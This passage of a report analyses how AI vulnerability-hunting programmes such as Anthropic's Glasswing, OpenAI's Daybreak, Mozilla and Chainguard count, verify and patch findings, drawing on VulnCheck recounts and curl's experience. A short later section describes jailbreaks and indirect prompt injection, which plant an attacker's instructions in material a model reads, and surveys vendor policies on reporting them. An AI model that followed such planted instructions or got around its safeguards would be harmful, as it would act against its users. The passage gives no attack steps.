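The dashboard includes a ledger, a list of cryptographic fingerprints of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 ledger entries marked as fixed in November. The patch rate varies by a factor of more than 20, depending on whether the numerator is 217 or 629 and whether the denominator is reports or candidates.

| Denominator | 629 patched upstream | 217 ledger entries marked fixed |
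|---|---|---|
| 5,087 reported to maintainers | 12.4% | 4.3% |
| 37,966 candidates | 1.7% | 0.6% |

The 12.4% figure is the most useful of the four for judging how maintainers have responded, because it compares the flaws they repaired with the flaws reported to them. The 1.7% mainly reflects the backlog of unreported candidates. It would fall further if Anthropic ran its models for another week and reported nothing, even if maintainers worked faster. Both percentages are far below the 94.2% given on the same page.

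In May, when the count stood at 97, Anthropic gave three reasons why it was low. First, the programme was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication. Second, Anthropic had probably missed some patches, because some maintainers fix flaws without an advisory and Anthropic then has to search for the patch with Claude. Third, maintainers were already overloaded. Several told Anthropic they had very little spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they had time to design patches.

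The first reason was much weaker by November, when every report sent by 22 May was more than 90 days old. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no patch that Anthropic knew of, though the true share may be lower because some reports were duplicates. The other two reasons remain plausible, but outsiders cannot tell how many flaws were patched silently. Overloaded maintainers help explain the delay, but unpatched flaws are just as dangerous whatever the cause.

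Review capacity limits the earlier stages. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) quoted Anthropic's statement of 8 October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic then had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November it had nearly 9,000 more candidates, but the firms had reviewed only 6,376 in total. Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a service that scans a project at its maintainers' request and leaves them to check the results.

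### VulnCheck's recounts

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has compared Anthropic's claims with public records since April. Anthropic had not published a full list of its CVE records, so he searched the CVE database for its name. In April he found 75 records that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in other companies' integrations with them, and 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators with the discovery. Firefox accounted for 28 of the 40. Only one, a FreeBSD flaw, was explicitly tied to Project Glasswing. Garrity acknowledged that his search could miss some records because the organisations that issue CVE numbers fill in the credit field differently.

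In June, Garrity reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger marked 27 findings as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 88 published advisories. The ledger listed CVE numbers for only 14 of the 27, though Garrity found numbers for all of them elsewhere. It omitted the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised at the launch, which the November dashboard does include. Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline.

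By September the ledger had grown, but it still did not match the dashboard. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed entries in the ledger, against 421 patches on the dashboard. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In these cases Anthropic's model had found a real flaw, but the report came too late to help. This may become more common. Anthropic said in November that it was seeing more cases of different people independently finding the same flaw (quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*).

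The most critical recount was VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November. In it, Garrity wrote that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The last row of this table, from Anthropic's dashboard, gives a different impression.

| | Early September | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
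| Candidates | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Ledger entries | 2,736 | 7,349 | +4,613 |
| Ledger entries marked fixed | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Ledger entries withdrawn | 245 | 419 | +174 |
| Ledger entries marked duplicate | 2 | 1,654 | +1,652 |
| Patched upstream, on the dashboard | 421 | 629 | +208 |

Anthropic therefore reported 208 new patches over a period in which VulnCheck counted 15. The two counts cover almost the same findings. According to the breakdown that Infosecurity Magazine published, the ledger had 4,866 entries reported to maintainers but not marked fixed. Adding the 217 fixed entries gives 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total. So roughly 400 findings that Anthropic counts as patched must still appear in the ledger as only reported.

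The most likely reason for the gap is delay. Anthropic reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure window closes, and under the policy then in force it generally waited 45 days after a patch. It has since lengthened some of these waits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was giving maintainers another 30 days on severe flaws that had already passed the 90-day deadline before publishing them on the dashboard. The 217 is better read as the number of fixes Anthropic has been willing to show in the ledger, and the 629 as its own estimate of all fixes. Outsiders can check much more of the 217 than of the 629.

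VulnCheck also described all 7,349 ledger entries as "made public", which is too generous to Anthropic. Before Anthropic contacts the maintainer, an entry contains only a date and a fingerprint. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the status, the discovery date and any severity ratings, but still doesn't name the software or the type of flaw. Most entries are at one of these two stages, so for now nobody else can tell whether the flaws behind them are real.

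The 1,654 duplicates mainly indicate that Anthropic had counted some of its own discoveries more than once. Anthropic's glossary reserves the "duplicate" label for two of its own findings that turn out to be the same bug. A finding that repeats an issue already known to others would normally be marked withdrawn. The same applies to a finding that Anthropic retracts or one whose edited details have given it a new fingerprint. VulnCheck attributed the growth in duplicates to outside discoveries: Garrity had warned that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic held on to them, and he took the new duplicates as evidence of this. VulnCheck gave the duplicates as 4.4% of all candidates, but their 23% share of ledger entries is more relevant because Anthropic could only mark duplicates in the ledger.

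In November, Anthropic corrected its October totals for all reports to maintainers, direct reports, and reports acknowledged, lowering all three. It explained on the dashboard that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings, and that it had also stopped counting some withdrawn ones. The effect was probably large, since Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, and the corrected count of direct reports was 3,225. If duplicates explain most of the difference, about a third of those reports were duplicates.

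This correction also raised the patch rate. The 629 patches would have been 9.3% of reports instead of 12.4% if all 1,654 duplicates had stayed in the total. Anthropic was right to remove them, because one patch fixes both copies of a bug. But it did not announce a similar correction to the number of candidates, which may also include many duplicates.

The duplicates and withdrawals cast less doubt on the true positive rate than Garrity suggested, because a duplicate can be a real flaw and most reported findings never went through the review on which the rate is based. They do show that the 6,009 confirmed findings may amount to fewer than 6,009 separate flaws.

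By November, VulnCheck had attributed 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published that year. Its list draws on CVE credits, GitHub advisories, Linux kernel changes and the ledger, so it includes work outside the dashboard, such as the early Firefox flaws. This partly explains why the list is nearly twice as long as Anthropic's 230 CVE records. VulnCheck concluded that it had tracked twice as many vulnerabilities as Anthropic had disclosed, but it reached that figure by comparing its 442 CVE records with the 217 ledger entries marked fixed, which are a different measure.

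Attackers had used two of the 442 flaws. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Garrity sees the low number as a reason to doubt Anthropic's warnings of danger. But the number would also be low if the programme worked, since its purpose was to let maintainers repair flaws before attackers found them. Attackers also use only a small share of known flaws, and many of the 442 were only a few months old. The two exploited flaws show that the danger is sometimes real, but they are too few to estimate how large it is.

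VulnCheck sells data that helps customers decide which vulnerabilities matter, so it benefits commercially from evidence that most new findings don't. But Garrity keeps his list of credited CVE records in a public repository where others can correct it, and his counts have held up better than some of his interpretations. He also repeatedly says that AI is a valuable tool for finding vulnerabilities.

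### Disagreement over severity

Claude rates the flaws it finds as more serious than other assessors do. In Anthropic's May figures, reviewers confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752 candidates that Claude had rated severe as high or critical. They judged another 493 to be real but less serious, and 165 not to be real. Echo compared Claude's ratings of the 27 findings that had CVE numbers with those of maintainers and independent scorers. Garrity compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings for the findings in the September ledger that both had rated.

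| Findings compared | High or critical according to Claude | High or critical according to others |
|---|---|---|
| 1,752 severe candidates, May | 100% | 62.4% (mostly outside firms) |
| 27 findings with CVE numbers, May | 85% | 63% (maintainers and independent scorers) |
| Findings rated by both, September | 91.5% | 51.3% (maintainers) |

Part of the gap comes from how the findings were chosen. If reviewers see only flaws that the model rated high or critical, they can remove flaws from that group but cannot add any. Any assessor whose ratings contain some error would therefore seem to overstate severity. This affects Echo's comparison less because it included four flaws that the model rated medium. Even there, the model overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 flaws and understated only one, and only one of its eight critical ratings was upheld.

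Two of Echo's examples suggest why. Mythos Preview rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, as critical because an attacker could interfere with other users' work. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. The model also rated a flaw in MinIO, a storage program, as critical. An outside firm rated it high, and the maintainers rated it medium because the attack required an administrator's access token and only let the attacker read data. A model that reads source code can easily miss such conditions because they depend on how people install and run the software.

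Maintainers' ratings have their own bias, because a project may prefer to describe its flaws as minor. The ratings also exist only where maintainers have published or supplied them, so the September figures leave out the many projects that have not responded. Garrity complained that Anthropic publishes its ratings without the CVSS details behind them, so readers cannot see where the assessors disagree. Anthropic's disclosure policy is generally to defer to the maintainer when the two disagree.

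In May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs. It used maintainers' or firms' severity ratings where it had them, but relied on Claude's for the 175 directly reported bugs. Up to a third of the total was therefore based on Claude's ratings alone.

### The curl reports

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, has published an unusually full account of what happened when his project received Anthropic's findings. Curl is a demanding test because it runs in billions of devices and its developers had already spent years checking it with conventional tools. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, wrote that other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities with CVE numbers.

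Stenberg was due to get access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. After weeks of delay, he agreed to let someone else run the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and send him the report, which arrived on 6 May. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", which the model itself had confirmed. After several hours of work, curl's security team judged that three were false alarms about documented behaviour, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

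The same report described about twenty bugs that the model did not classify as vulnerabilities, and almost all were real. Stenberg was pleased with them, but he saw no sign that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier tools, and he attributed the excitement about it mainly to marketing. He acknowledged that curl was only one project and that the tools he had used first had found the easier bugs. He also considered AI tools in general far better than traditional ones at finding security flaws.

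In the autumn, curl joined OSS Scanner. On 5 November it received reports of 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and the rest low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. VulnCheck's November article gave interim results for 34 of the 45. The maintainers had confirmed six, decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and not yet ruled on nine. Stenberg later gave the verdict on all 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

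| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report urged curl to replace safe code with a version that would have created the very flaw it warned about.

The maintainers judged that only 11% of the 45 reports described a vulnerability, but 41 reports (91%) identified a genuine problem in the code. A reviewer who counts every real bug, including those outside a project's threat model, could arrive at a figure close to the one on Anthropic's dashboard, while a maintainer who counts only bugs that endanger users would consider most of the reports mislabelled. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the 6,009 confirmed findings would fail the maintainer's test, and curl is a poor guide to the average project because it has so few serious flaws left.

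The 11% also depends on curl's standards, which were changing. Its maintainers had decided to raise the bar for a low-severity vulnerability and now class more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, so the same batch might have scored higher a year earlier. Stenberg took this into account and still concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often called bugs vulnerabilities. About 80% of them turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received from all sources earlier in the year.

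Volunteers and staff at curl did most of the work. Stenberg filed the reports over several days to spread it out. Some came with patches that were nearly right, but more often someone had to read a long report and write the fix. When he published the results, eleven of the problems were still unfixed. He thought curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

### The partners' totals

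Anthropic's largest numbers come from its partners and are the hardest for outsiders to check. On 22 May, Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a little over a month. Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. The company gave few details beyond some examples. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical, about 4% of the announced total. Cloudflare's own team also judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

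The total is based on what partners told Anthropic about their own code. Anthropic did not publish a breakdown by partner or say who rated the flaws or whether all the partners used the same scale. These details matter because assessors disagree so much about severity. If the partners relied on the model's ratings, and other assessors would have upheld only 51% to 63% of them, ten thousand severe flaws would become about 5,000 to 6,000. If the partners' own engineers had already re-rated the flaws, the total would not need this reduction.

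Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help attackers until users had installed patches, and it promised to publish much more afterwards. That is a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but a company could still publish counts by partner or by assessor. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known computer security writer Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the data and objected that the company was asking the public to trust it.

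A much larger total followed on 6 October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that partners had found at least 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of them had so far been rated high or critical. Because the partner figure came from a survey of a limited number of partners, Anthropic called it an undercount and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

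Multiplying by five would be reasonable if about a fifth of the partners had answered and the others had found as many flaws on average. But partners with impressive results may have been more willing to answer, and partners differ greatly in how much code they own. A single large software company could account for much of the 129,000. Without the number of respondents and the spread of their answers, a reader cannot tell whether five is too high or too low.

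It is also unclear what the partners counted. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVE records published worldwide in 2026 by early November, fewer than the partners' total for four months. Many of the partners' findings therefore cannot have their own CVE records. Some may be in internal systems that no customer runs, where a company can fix a flaw without telling anyone. Others may be minor weaknesses, or several findings may share one record. Open-source flaws on the dashboard will eventually become public if Anthropic keeps to its policy, but flaws that partners found and fixed on their own servers may never become public.

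## Other companies' figures and reports of flaws in AI systems

Some companies that use Anthropic's models, and some that compete with it, also publish vulnerability figures. A few look for and fix flaws in their own products, while others report flaws to the volunteers who maintain open-source projects, and this difference affects almost every figure they publish.

### Companies that repair their own code

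Mozilla credits Claude Mythos Preview with finding 271 security bugs that the company fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives an unusually clear breakdown of that figure and of the 423 security bugs fixed in April 2026. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. It attributed roughly a third of the 111 to Mythos Preview, a third to other AI models and a third to methods such as fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs). AI models therefore found about 345 of the 423 bugs, or four-fifths, not counting any that outsiders found with AI.

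In 2025, Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. Some of the bugs behind the jump to 423 were very old, so the increase doesn't mean that Firefox suddenly became more dangerous. Mozilla opened a sample of 12 reports early so that others could judge them, and two described bugs that were 15 and 20 years old.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It rates a bug high if ordinary browsing could trigger it and the crash shows certain signs of memory corruption. Its engineers assume that any such bug might be usable in an attack, and they generally don't write one to check. An attacker usually needs several bugs to take over Firefox, because the browser isolates the part that handles web pages. In an earlier test, described in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic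 model, the Firefox flaws it had found and let it try several hundred times to write working attacks. It succeeded with two of the flaws, and only in a test version without some of the browser's defences. Newer models would probably do better, but a high rating from Mozilla still mostly reflects the type of error rather than proof that an attacker could use it.

Counting CVE records would give a very different total. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself, so three CVE records cover 316 bugs in Firefox 150. That figure exceeds 271 because it includes bugs found by other methods. Google lists fixes to its Chrome browser individually. In its August release notes for Chrome 152, Google (2026) announced 327 security fixes and gave CVE numbers and reporters' names. Mozilla also pointed out that some browser makers create no CVE records for flaws they find themselves.

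Google reported a larger figure in *Stronger with every update* (2026), saying it had fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* reported that Google had patched more than 1,800 in the year by late July. Google attributes much of the increase to a search tool built on its Gemini models, but the 1,072 include bugs found by other methods and by people outside Google. Outside reports also rose sharply, and by March Google had received more than in all of 2025. The release notes separate Google's discoveries from outsiders', but the credit "Reported by Google" doesn't show whether an AI model or an engineer found the bug.

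Google also uses Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities, and CodeMender, which repairs them. Every 24 hours, these tools check changes to Chrome. In May they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, including a critical one. Google promises to disclose every security bug that reaches Chrome's main public version, but flaws stopped earlier need not appear in any public record. Outsiders therefore have to take Google's word for the May figure, although it may describe the most useful work.

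The 2,000 bugs that Anthropic reported for Cloudflare, 400 of them severe, were in Cloudflare's own systems. Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic model can chain bugs into exploits, Cloudflare* that Cloudflare had run the model on more than 50 internal and open-source repositories. Outsiders could eventually check the bugs in the open-source repositories, but the published total doesn't separate those bugs from the rest.

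### Companies that report to other people

Patch the Planet, part of OpenAI's Daybreak security programme, pays expert researchers to find and fix flaws in open-source projects with the help of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's current *Daybreak* page gives totals for 41 codebases: 858 issues identified, 263 patches produced and 143 patches accepted by maintainers. Maintainers have accepted 54% of the patches, enough to fix 17% of the issues if each patch fixes one. OpenAI describes the issues as findings that still need validation, so some of the 858 may not be real flaws. An accepted patch may also still be waiting for the project's next release.

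Much larger figures come from Codex Security, an AI agent, formerly called Aardvark, that OpenAI's customers use on their own code. By June it had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), an announcement of new tools. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically judged more than 500,000 to be fixed. A graphic in the announcement labeled the larger number simply "Fixed findings". OpenAI did not give the total number of findings, so readers can't calculate what share was fixed. It also didn't explain how the automatic check worked. A finding might disappear because someone repaired the flaw or because someone deleted the code for another reason.

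Google's earlier work on other people's software produced smaller counts. Big Sleep's first batch contained twenty flaws in open-source projects. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* noted that Google was initially withholding the details. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months.

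Athena is a coalition led by Chainguard, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software. Its members submit flaws privately, and Chainguard removes duplicates and prepares fixes before the flaws become public. At its launch in June, Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and shipped 2,000 patches across 500 projects, according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*. Three weeks later, Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* put the total at more than 40,000 findings processed, 42% of them high or critical severity. The coalition's current page, Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks*, lists 21,175 "validated zero days".

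Chainguard has not explained how the 21,175 relate to the 40,000. If the smaller figure is what remained of the same findings after checks, almost half were duplicates or mistakes. "Zero day" usually means a flaw that the maintainers don't yet know about, but Chainguard said in July that a large share of the flaws it handles exist only in old versions and that maintainers have already fixed them in the current one. If the total includes such flaws, "zero day" is a misleading name for them, although they still endanger anyone running the old version and many will never get a CVE number. The July post also gave two different figures, 7% and 11%, for the share of flaws in packages more than five years old.

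| Figure | Unit counted | Published denominator | Who confirmed it | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla: 271 | Bugs found by Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150 | 423 fixes from all sources in April; no count of candidates | Mozilla | Partly, from public code and 12 opened reports |
| Google: 1,072 | Security bugs fixed in Chrome 149 and 150, from all sources | None | Google | Largely, once it lifts restrictions on bug details |
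| Google: over 20 | Flaws that Big Sleep and CodeMender blocked in May | None | Google | No |
| Google DeepMind: 72 | CodeMender fixes added to open-source projects | None | Maintainers | Partly, from public code |
| Cloudflare: 2,000 | Bugs in its own important systems | None | Cloudflare | Only those in open-source code |
| OpenAI: 143 | Patches accepted by open-source projects | 858 issues and 263 patches | Maintainers | Partly, from public code |
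| OpenAI: over 500,000 | Customers' findings judged to be fixed | None | An automatic check | No |
| Chainguard: 21,175 | "Validated zero days" in open-source packages | None for the same date | Not stated | Only after disclosure |

### Why the totals cannot be added or ranked

Adding these figures would count many flaws more than once. *Security and Vendor response*, Saini's analysis for the open-source industry body OpenUK, notes that many of the findings submitted to Athena came from Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Cloudflare takes part in both Glasswing and Athena, so a flaw it found in an open-source library using Mythos Preview could be counted in Cloudflare's 2,000, Anthropic's total for its partners and Athena's 21,175.

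Joint projects can also lead to double counting. Before Mozilla used Mythos Preview, Ben Asher and colleagues at Anthropic sent it 112 reports from Claude Opus 4.6, which yielded 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic publicised the 22 as its model's discoveries, and Mozilla counted the same flaws among those it had fixed. Both descriptions were accurate, but adding the two counts would give 44 flaws when there were only 22.

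Figures from one source can also look independent after several companies have cited them. Saini listed Anthropic's estimate of 6,202 severe flaws in open-source software alongside a figure of 3,900 that IBM had cited for the same model. In Anthropic's May data, reviewers upheld 62.4% of the severe ratings they checked, and 62.4% of 6,202 is about 3,870. IBM's figure is therefore probably an estimate of how many of the 6,202 flaws reviewers would confirm as severe.

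Ranking the companies is also hard, because a company that repairs its own code controls how many patches it releases. Mozilla had fixed all 271 bugs it announced, with code from more than 100 people. A company that reports flaws to volunteers can offer a patch, but someone else has to accept it. Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard by November, and OpenAI's 143 accepted patches come to 17% of its issues. These percentages are very weak evidence of whether Mozilla's tools are better than OpenAI's.

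Chainguard acknowledged this difficulty, estimating that only about 6% of the findings from "one major program" had led to fixes in the original projects. It didn't name the programme, but Anthropic's May totals of 97 patches for 1,596 reports also give about 6%. Chainguard thought even well-run disclosure might reach only half the projects, because many maintainers are unreachable, exhausted or no longer involved.

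Saini wanted companies to publish the share of findings that end in a fix to the original project, and how long everyone else waits for a fix after paying members receive it. According to Saini, no vendor published either. OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals now allow a rough calculation of the share, but the delay remains unknown. Athena's members get repaired packages 30 days before disclosure, so a count of Athena's patches includes some that most users cannot yet install.

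Disclosure rules also affect how much of each total becomes public. Anthropic sets deadlines for publishing the flaws it reports, but OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit the company to any. OpenAI usually waits for the maintainer's explicit consent, though it may publish without it if, for instance, attackers are already using the flaw or the maintainer doesn't respond. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains the lack of deadlines by saying that OpenAI's models would find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to repair properly.

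Waiting for consent before publishing flaws is considerate towards maintainers, but it makes the public record harder to interpret. If two companies each report 100 flaws a month for a year, the one that publishes everything after 90 days will have made about 900 flaws public by the end of the year. The one that waits for consent, and gets it for half of its reports, will have published at most 600. The difference would be due only to their publication policies. On the other hand, OpenAI requires a security engineer to review every report before it goes out, so its reports may contain fewer false alarms than those Anthropic sends without independent review.

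*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, found that claims by vendors and researchers were rarely comparable. It proposed judging a system by the share of its results that the recipient, such as a maintainer or an independent reviewer, considers correct. None of the company totals in the table gives that share for vulnerabilities. The closest figure for repairs is OpenAI's 143 accepted patches out of 263, although maintainers may not have looked at some of the other 120.

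### Whether the patches work

A patch doesn't always remove the flaw, so a count of patches can overstate how many flaws were fixed. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. If the same rate applied to OpenAI's 143 accepted patches, about ten would be incomplete. Their review also found that repair was the least measured of the tasks it examined, so there is less evidence about AI-written patches than about AI-found bugs.

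The password-manager company 1Password tested such patches in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The researchers chose six recently disclosed flaws, in Linux, Chrome, the Exim mail server and three other programs. Each fix required changes in several places and was recent enough that the models had probably not seen it in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 tried to repair every flaw under three technical set-ups and with nine prompts, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the repair. Twenty attempts at each combination produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

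Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% removed the flaw without side effects. Another 20.1% removed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, created a new one or did both. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. The models produced a clean fix 31% of the time with correct information and 15% of the time with incorrect information.

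Even among the successful patches, more than a third were fragile, because they blocked one route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, an attacker could send text that the program would run as a command. Both models often filtered out certain characters, but a proper repair would have replaced the component that ran the text. The filtered version would pass a test that only repeats the original attack, although a differently worded attack might still work. If fragile patches are excluded, fewer than 31% of all attempts succeeded.

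These results probably understate what AI can do. 1Password deliberately picked hard cases and included misleading prompts, and it later acknowledged feedback that its cost limits and default tool settings may have limited the models' performance. CyberScoop noted that the tests omitted newer models such as Mythos and GPT-5.6-Sol. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reported that the best set-ups in early 2026 correctly patched about 45 of a broader set of 63 flaws, up from 33 in a 2025 test.

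The 26% also does not apply to patches that maintainers have accepted, because nobody had reviewed 1Password's patches before the researchers judged them. The findings cast more doubt on totals that rely on automatic checks. Anthropic told 1Password that verification should involve running the repaired program rather than just inspecting the code, and that experts should still make the final decision. A company could make its patch count more informative by stating which of these checks each patch passed.

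### Counting flaws in AI systems

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary programming errors. In September 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* described a flaw in OpenAI's coding agent that let an attacker run commands on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious folder. The flaw received a CVE number and OpenAI issued an update, so it is as easy to count as a flaw in a browser.

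Flaws in a model's behaviour are much harder to count. They include jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards, and prompt injections, which plant an attacker's instructions in its input. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in a web page or other material the model reads. Google calls this an open challenge for browsers that act on a user's behalf. Google aims to make such attacks difficult and costly, but this work may never produce a patch that it could count.

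There is also no agreed unit for counting flaws in AI systems. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that weaknesses in these systems are generally not specific to one model. If a single technique works on 12 models from five developers, a database could reasonably record one flaw, five or 12. The CVE rule that products with the same faulty code share a number doesn't help much, because the models may have no code in common.

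Reported flaws in AI systems are also hard to verify, because reproducing them may require the model or its training data, which companies often keep secret. If a developer changes a model on its own servers, outsiders can no longer repeat the original test.

### Which reports AI vendors accept

A vendor's policy determines which flaws people report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, taken from nine lists by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for reporting policies on company websites, bug bounty platforms (which handle rewards for people who report flaws) and search engines. They found that 96 companies (36%) had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

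The policies that did address AI differed greatly in what they accepted:

| Type of problem | Share of policies that put it in scope |
|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals, such as access to private data | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
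| Hallucination (made-up information) | 17% |

These percentages cover only the small group of vendors that mention AI flaws, so they probably make the industry look more welcoming than it is. Of the 264 companies, Piao and colleagues classed 46 as proactive because those companies explained which AI reports they wanted. Another 115 had policies that did not mention AI, and 103 either rejected AI reports or had no reporting channel.

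A vendor may have good reasons to exclude jailbreaks from its bounty programme. It might receive thousands of prompts that exploit one known weakness, and it may prefer to have a team other than security handle harmful output. But if it excludes them, a report of "no valid jailbreaks" means only that the programme didn't accept any. Two vendors' totals are comparable only if their policies cover the same problems.

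Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents linked to 47 of the vendors. Most incidents concerned harmful or false content, while vendors and academic researchers focused on technical attacks. The public therefore hears most about the problems that vendors are least likely to accept as vulnerabilities. The study covers only written policies, and a company without one may still handle a report well.

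### FLARE-AI and the incident databases

A newer system, FLARE-AI, could help with reports that have nowhere obvious to go. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, anyone can fill in a form about a flaw or incident, and FLARE-AI turns it into a standard report that computers can read. The person reporting then chooses the recipients, such as AI developers, sites that host models, government agencies and incident databases.

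One option is to send the report to CERT/CC, whose experts review it and, if they think it warranted, contact all the companies whose products may share the flaw. They can also issue a CVE number. This helps because people usually report an AI flaw to one vendor and don't check whether others have the same problem. A common format would also make duplicates easier to spot. But it doesn't define what counts as one flaw, and if several recipients publish their own totals, each could count the same report.

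Incident databases record events that normally involve harm or a threat of harm, whereas a vulnerability can exist for years before anyone uses it. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections, with sizes updated to June 2025. The largest, run by the OECD, had more than 4,500 entries, and the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, had more than 1,000. Four had 53 or fewer. Only one collection focused on the security of AI systems, while most of the others mixed security cases with ethical problems or crimes committed with AI.

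Five of the nine relied on public information such as news stories and research papers. These can include a chatbot's embarrassing answer that reached the newspapers, but will usually miss an attack that a company dealt with privately. Three took direct submissions, and one used anonymous reports. The OECD's common format for incidents has 29 fields, including who suffered harm and how, but none for the attacker or the weakness that made the attack possible. A researcher could use such a database to study which harms attract attention, but not to estimate how many vulnerabilities a company's models have. A vendor with many entries may just have more users and more press coverage than its competitors.

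## What public vulnerability records show

VulnCheck could count Anthropic's findings independently because many of them could be traced in public records. The same records can be used to test company claims about AI and security more broadly. If AI tools helped a vendor find thousands of real flaws, the vendor should have disclosed more flaws than before, and its disclosures should have grown faster than those of vendors without the tools. Lists of exploited vulnerabilities can then show whether attackers used the additional flaws. But vendors, researchers and database staff decide what enters these records, and their choices create biases too.

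### Biases in the records

At the Black Hat security conference in 2013, Steve Christey, an editor of the CVE list, and Brian Martin, who worked on a separate vulnerability database, gave a talk called "Buying Into the Bias". They criticised the common practice of ranking products by the number of flaws on record. They explained that these counts depended on which products researchers chose to study, which findings they published, how each database divided flaws into entries and how it scored them.

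Vendors that issue their own CVE numbers can also keep a flaw out of public CVE records. Security researcher Quentin Kaiser found a flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi software that lets a nearby attacker take over a home router. Hackaday (2026) reported that Broadcom had quietly released an incomplete fix in 2018 and refused to assign a CVE number. CERT/CC closed Kaiser's case on the day it was opened because Broadcom issues its own CVE numbers. Kaiser roughly estimates that the flaw affects more than 1.5 million devices in Belgium alone.

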